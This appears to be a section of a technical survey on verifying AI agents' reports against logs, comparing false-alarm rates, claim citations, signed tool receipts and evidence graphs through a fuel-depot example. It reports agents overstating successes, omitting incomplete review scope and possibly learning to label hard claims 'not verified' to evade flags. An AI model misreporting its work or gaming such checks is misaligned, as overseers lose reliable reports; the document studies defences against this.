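None of these studies shows what share of false alarms comes from late entries, missing entries, rounding, retries or differences in level between claims and log events. Adeniji and colleagues come closest with seven classes of measurement problem, including behaviour that a rule can't represent, answers that a parser misses and runs that a step limit or server failure cuts short. They give examples and counts for individual classes, but the counts have different denominators, so they can't be combined into a breakdown. Vectra AI cites a 2026 survey of 307 security practitioners in which 66% of false positives came from vendor-supplied rules, but this figure doesn't show why the rules failed.

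The available figures also measure different things:

| Checker | What one flag concerns | Who judged the flags | Flags judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | One claim in a coding report | The researchers, using the session's records | 42 of 463 (9%) |
| Scorer for industrial tasks | One decision to stop or change course | Experts reading the report | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Detector of quiet corrections | One wrong calculator result | Two annotators, separately | 3 of 23 (13%) and 7 of 28 (25%) |

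Averaging these percentages would be meaningless. Only the first row comes from a checker of individual claims in reports. In all these studies, the checking was done after the run, on saved records, so they don't measure false alarms caused by log entries that arrive late. Both Yang and colleagues and Smyth and colleagues studied only coding agents, whose harnesses usually keep a detailed local record. Checking an agent that orders fuel or sends email depends more on other companies' logs, so its false-alarm rate could be much higher.

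FaithDetector produced only 42 false alarms, too few for a useful breakdown by cause. If they were divided equally among six causes, each would account for seven, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 31%. Estimating that share to within five percentage points would take roughly 210 false alarms, which would mean checking about 12,000 claims at FaithDetector's rate.

Assigning one cause to each false alarm can also mislead, because an alarm may have several. The checker flagged the depot total because no tool had printed 48,000. Even if it had been able to add and round, it could not have confirmed the total at 10:00, because two of the three amounts were missing from the entries it searched.

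Operators can avoid this problem by saving the logs as they stood when the checker ran, along with entries that arrived later. They can then rerun the check, first with one remedy at a time and then with several together. Gurram similarly switched off individual scoring rules. In the depot example, one remedy is enough for each of the three requests, but the flag on the total disappears only when the checker applies all of those remedies and also adds and rounds.

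## Reports that cite the record behind each claim

Many of the false alarms described so far arose because the checker had to guess which log events an agent's sentence referred to. It searched for the wrong words, under the wrong run identifier or too early. The agent made the calls, so it is often better able to identify those events. It can write each claim as a short record with a type (such as "request accepted"), an object (such as depot A), a quantity and the identifiers of the supporting log events.

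Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built a version of this design in which an agent may declare a task complete only after ordinary code has verified its claims. Each claim has the form:

(slot, value, evidence IDs, transform)

A slot is a required part of the answer, such as total demand. The transform is the calculation that produces the value, chosen from a fixed list that includes sums, differences and ratios. A separate contract, which the agent doesn't write, lists the required slots, the permitted transforms, the entities and dates that the evidence must cover, and the numeric tolerance.

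### The depot report with citations

In this form, the fuel agent's sentence becomes four claims:

| Type | Object | Quantity | Supporting events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request accepted | Depot A | 16,200 litres | Main run, call 13 |
| Request accepted | Depot B | 15,900 litres | Main run, call 12 |
| Request accepted | Depot C | 15,750 litres | Sub-agent's run, event 3 |
| Sum, rounded to the nearest thousand | Depots A, B and C | 48,000 litres | The three claims above |

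The checker doesn't have to split the sentence with a language model or choose which part of the log to search. For depot B, it retrieves call 12 and compares the depot, amount and status with the claim. The earlier timeout no longer matters, because the claim doesn't mention the number of attempts. For the total, the report gives the amounts to add and how far the agent rounded, so the checker no longer has to infer the rounding from the trailing zeros.

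The citation for depot C works only if the sub-agent returned its event identifiers with its result, and a background sub-agent may not have done so by the time the main agent reports. The table also doesn't show that there were only three depots, so to check "all three", the checker needs the list of depots from the user's request or a contract.

Citations don't remove the delay for depot A. The entry for call 13 still appears only at 10:04, so the checker should return "undetermined" at 10:00.

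### Code that recalculates the answer

Liu's checker first confirms that the claims belong to the right task and log. It then checks that every required slot has a value, and that the cited events exist, succeeded and concern the right entity and dates. Finally, it repeats the calculation and compares the result with the claim. If any step fails, the agent must keep working.

Liu tested this on 36 synthetic tasks, each with one correct set of claims and eight faulty versions. The checker accepted all 36 correct sets and none of the 288 faulty ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that judged completion from the full log, accepted 56 of the faulty versions and failed to accept 18 of the correct sets.

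The correct claims in that test were supplied in advance, but in a second study agents proposed their own. In that study, 66 runs began with all the necessary evidence in place. The checker wrongly made the agent continue in none of them, while the model reading the full log did so in 21. Even if the runs were independent, zero errors in 66 would be compatible with a true error rate as high as about 4.5%. The tasks also suited the method, because each had an answer that code could calculate from a small database.

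### How NabaOS signs and checks receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, an agent runtime that combines citations with signed receipts. It works in six steps:

1. The user makes a request.
2. The runtime runs the tool and creates a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results and selected facts, such as a sender's name. It signs the receipt with a secret key.
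3. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
4. The model writes its answer and tags each factual claim with a source and, where there is one, a receipt identifier.
5. Code checks each claim according to its source.
6. The user sees the answer with trust labels ranging from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

The source categories come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified ways of knowing:

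| Source of the claim | Example | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | The receipt is genuine, and its count and facts match |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | The emails behind the inference exist |
| Testimony | "Reuters expects interest rates to rise" | The agent fetched a Reuters page |
| Absence | "No emails matched your query" | The tool returned no results |
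| Ungrounded opinion | A claim with no tool evidence | Nothing, so the code labels it unverifiable |

Another category covers comparisons. No email states that Alice is worried, but the inference may be reasonable, and a checker with only two verdicts would have to either pass or fail it. The inference category avoids that choice, but the code checks only that the emails exist, not that the conclusion follows from them.

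The runtime can't issue receipts for calls it doesn't control, such as those inside another company's web agent. For these calls, NabaOS checks the result by fetching the cited pages again, repeating calculations, checking dates and consulting other sources. These checks can cause false alarms if, for instance, a page has changed since the agent read it. In Basu's example, an agent reports a closing share price of $150, and NabaOS flags it because another source gives $148.50. Both figures could be right if only one source adjusts past prices for dividends.

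A NabaOS receipt shows what reached the runtime. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which the service that received the call signs the receipt and submits it to a log outside the agent's control. A receipt from depot B's server would be stronger evidence that the depot had accepted the order, but the depot would have to adopt the scheme.

### NabaOS's false alarms

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed responses in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained inserted errors, 200 of each type:

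| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A changed fact, such as a different sender | 89.1% |
| A changed count, such as five emails instead of three | 87.6% |
| An inference worded as a fact from the tool | 82.3% |
| A link to a page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the average of these six equally large groups is 87.2%.

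NabaOS flagged 4% of the correct responses (about 24 of 600). A method that scored how similar in meaning each claim was to the tool's output flagged 18%, often because a correct paraphrase fell below the threshold. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any difference between the answers produced false alarms on 12%. The receipts therefore seem to have prevented many false alarms caused by wording.

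The results for the trust labels are less favourable. Of the claims that NabaOS labelled "Unreliable", 23.4% were correct, making those warnings false alarms. Among "Ungrounded" claims, 71.2% were correct, so an operator who treated this label as a warning would mostly be flagging true claims. NabaOS also treats a response as entirely ungrounded if the model leaves out the tags, so a truthful agent can lose its trust rating because of a formatting mistake. This happened in about 8% of responses from Claude and 15% from open-weight models.

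The benchmark also contained far more false responses than true ones. If only 5% of responses were false, just over half of the flags would be correct at the published detection and false-alarm rates.

The inserted errors resemble only some of the mistakes in natural reports. Changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" creates a direct conflict with one receipt. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that unsupported claims in real coding sessions tended to be outcomes without the necessary action, or counts without a record, such as "modified 39 files" when the log showed only a handful of writes. But an agent could truthfully make that claim after running one script that changed 39 files, even if no receipt contained the number 39. The natural errors in Yang and colleagues' study were also mostly overstated successes. We can therefore learn little from NabaOS's results about how often it would flag true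 claims of these kinds.

Basu writes that changing a receipt's result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula leaves out both the count and the selected facts. The model can't edit stored receipts, so this gap doesn't help it misreport. The gap matters in a later dispute if someone with access to the stored receipts could have changed a count.

### Linking claims to evidence during or after writing

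NabaOS relies on the agent to cite its evidence. LEDGER, from Kim and colleagues, instead has a second model build a graph from the session's records, so the agent needs no changes. The graph's links have types such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". In one session, an agent analysed air-quality data with a script that failed because an optional software package was missing. The graph connected the failure to the repair, the successful second run and the final report, so a reviewer could see that the failed command didn't contradict the report. Kim and colleagues present two such cases but no error rates, so it is unclear how often the second model links a true claim to the wrong event.

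*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each claim as a separate record, linked to the evidence and to the exact value it relies on. If a paper states that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, the claim's record would point to the relevant row of the results. A verifier then adds a verdict of "supported", "unsupported", "contradicted" or "needs human review". Later verdicts don't erase earlier ones, so the record for a claim about depot A could show "needs human review" at 10:00 and "supported" at 10:04.

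Other researchers train the model to record its evidence as it writes. *GenProve* (2026) does this for answers based on documents, labelling the link between each sentence and its evidence as a quotation, a compression or an inference. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels for agents that answer questions about images with tools such as text recognition and web search. Each sentence comes with the tool call that supports it, the relevant part of the tool's output and the type of link. During training, an answer earns no reward if any of its citations fails a check.

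Citations add a new cause of false alarms, because a true sentence can cite the wrong event. After training on examples, 68.4% of the links that TRACER produced matched the reference links. Further training with rewards raised this to 89.2%. Some of the remaining links may have been acceptable, since a sentence can have more than one valid source.

Inconsistent numbering of calls can also cause false alarms. Yu and colleagues' instructions for writing citations number calls by their position in the run, so if the second call is the first to use text recognition, it is `OCR_2`. Their instructions for checking citations define the number as how many times that tool has been called, which would make the same call `OCR_1`. A checker that followed this definition literally would reject a correct citation. TRACER's high scores suggest that the checking model usually didn't follow it literally.

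| System | Who links claims to evidence | Who judges the support |
|---|---|---|
| Liu's checker | The agent | Code that repeats the calculation |
| NabaOS | The agent | Code with a rule for each source |
| TRACER | The agent, sentence by sentence | A language model |
| LEDGER | A second model | A human reviewer |

A graph built by a second model suits agents that an operator can't retrain, but citations from the agent are easier to check automatically. Neither shows that the agent relied on the evidence when it wrote the sentence, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge for their own system. This hardly matters when checking completed actions, because whether a request reached depot A doesn't depend on what the agent had in mind when it wrote the report.

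### Genuine receipts for unsupported claims

A citation can point to a real event that doesn't support the claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a receipt's integrity separately from whether it supports the claim.

Their receipts link the exact text of a claim to its source passage and the steps of the run that produced it. In one test, the researchers swapped parts between records, for example by attaching one claim's receipt to another claim. The software detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. In another test, it rejected all 144 receipts the researchers had damaged, but it accepted all 16 claims designed to exploit its check of whether a source supports a claim.

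That test mainly required at least half of the claim's words to appear in the source. By that standard, "Depot B rejected the order for 15,900 litres" would count as support for "Depot B accepted the order for 15,900 litres", because only one word differs.

Hu and colleagues then added a guard that looks for conflicting numbers, names and statements. On 384 independently labelled pairs of claims and passages, it wrongly accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims. If half the pairs were supported, the published scores imply that it also wrongly rejected 28 of the 192 supported claims, or 15%, even though it had the right passage for each.

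Narrower claims take less judgment to check. A checker can compare "Depot B's server accepted a request for 15,900 litres" with a log event field by field. It can't do that with "I arranged the fuel delivery", which might also imply that a truck is available and that someone will be there to receive the fuel. But the user may care more about the delivery than about the server's reply.

### Claims that fit no type

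A fixed list of types works best for claims about actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each outcome claim, such as "the bug is fixed", to the action that verified it, and marking outcomes that have no such action. "No check recorded" would be an accurate label. A checker that treated every missing check as an error would repeat FaithDetector's false alarm over `npm install`.

A claim that something didn't happen has no event to cite. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) checks a claim that the agent used a tool against only the cited events, but it checks a claim that the agent never used a tool against all recorded calls. The verdict on "I didn't touch the production database" would still depend on whether the log was complete. Claims that code can't check go to a separate faithfulness checker, so part of the report is still open to interpretation.

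A form can also turn a true statement into a false one. Suppose depot C's supplier warns that delivery might slip to Thursday. If the form has only a field for the delivery date, the agent must either omit the warning or enter "Thursday", which is more definite than the warning. A free-text field avoids this, although the checker then has to interpret prose again. If agents often use the free-text field for the same kind of statement, the operator can add a type for it.

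A related weakness of Liu's contract is that it can omit something the user needed. The checker will then accept an incomplete answer because every listed slot has support.

### Keeping the prose and the fields consistent

Most users will still want a readable message. If the agent writes both the message and the structured claims, the two can disagree. The fields might correctly contain 15,900 litres for depot B while the message has 19,500. A checker that reads only the fields would pass the report, and the user would see the wrong amount.

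Hu and colleagues reduce this risk by recording where each claim begins and ends in the final answer, so the software checks the same text the user reads. This doesn't cover sentences without a receipt, but the instructions Yu and colleagues used to create training examples require the cited sentences to make up the whole answer.

Another solution is to generate the message from the fields. For the depot report, a template could produce:

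"The depots' servers accepted fuel requests for A (16,200 litres), B (15,900) and C (15,750). The total is about 48,000 litres."

Every number then comes from a field the checker has read. The template still needs careful wording. If it used "will deliver" instead of "accepted", every report would be overstated, though a programmer could correct them all by changing one line.

The message should also list what nobody has checked, such as "Not verified: delivery dates". Code can write these entries more reliably than the agent can, by comparing the list of required items with the cited events. When Smyth and colleagues asked agents to describe the scope of their reviews, 774 reviews were incomplete, and the agents said so in only 152 of them. If the user asked for a review of 60 files and the log contains evidence that the agent read 48, the code can list the other 12. It should label them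 "no evidence of reading", since the log may be missing entries.

Agents might also learn to mark every difficult claim as "not verified" to avoid flags. An operator should therefore count the required items that have support as well as the claims that are wrong.

### Defining "fuel ordered"

Structured reports remove most of the searching. The checker no longer has to split sentences, guess which events they refer to or find the amounts behind a total. Someone still has to decide what counts as support, and now does so when defining each type. For "fuel ordered", the definition might contain these rules:

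| Question | Possible rule | True report that fails the rule |
|---|---|---|
| What proves an order? | The server returned an order number | The depot confirmed the order by phone |
| When do two attempts count as one order? | When they have the same idempotency key | The first attempt never arrived, and the retry had a new key |
| Which depots are required? | Those in the user's original request | The user later cancelled one of them |

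A model that checks prose makes these decisions separately for each sentence and may make them inconsistently. A type definition applies one decision to every report, so a bad rule is easier to find and correct. Until someone corrects it, though, the checker will flag every true report of an order confirmed by phone.
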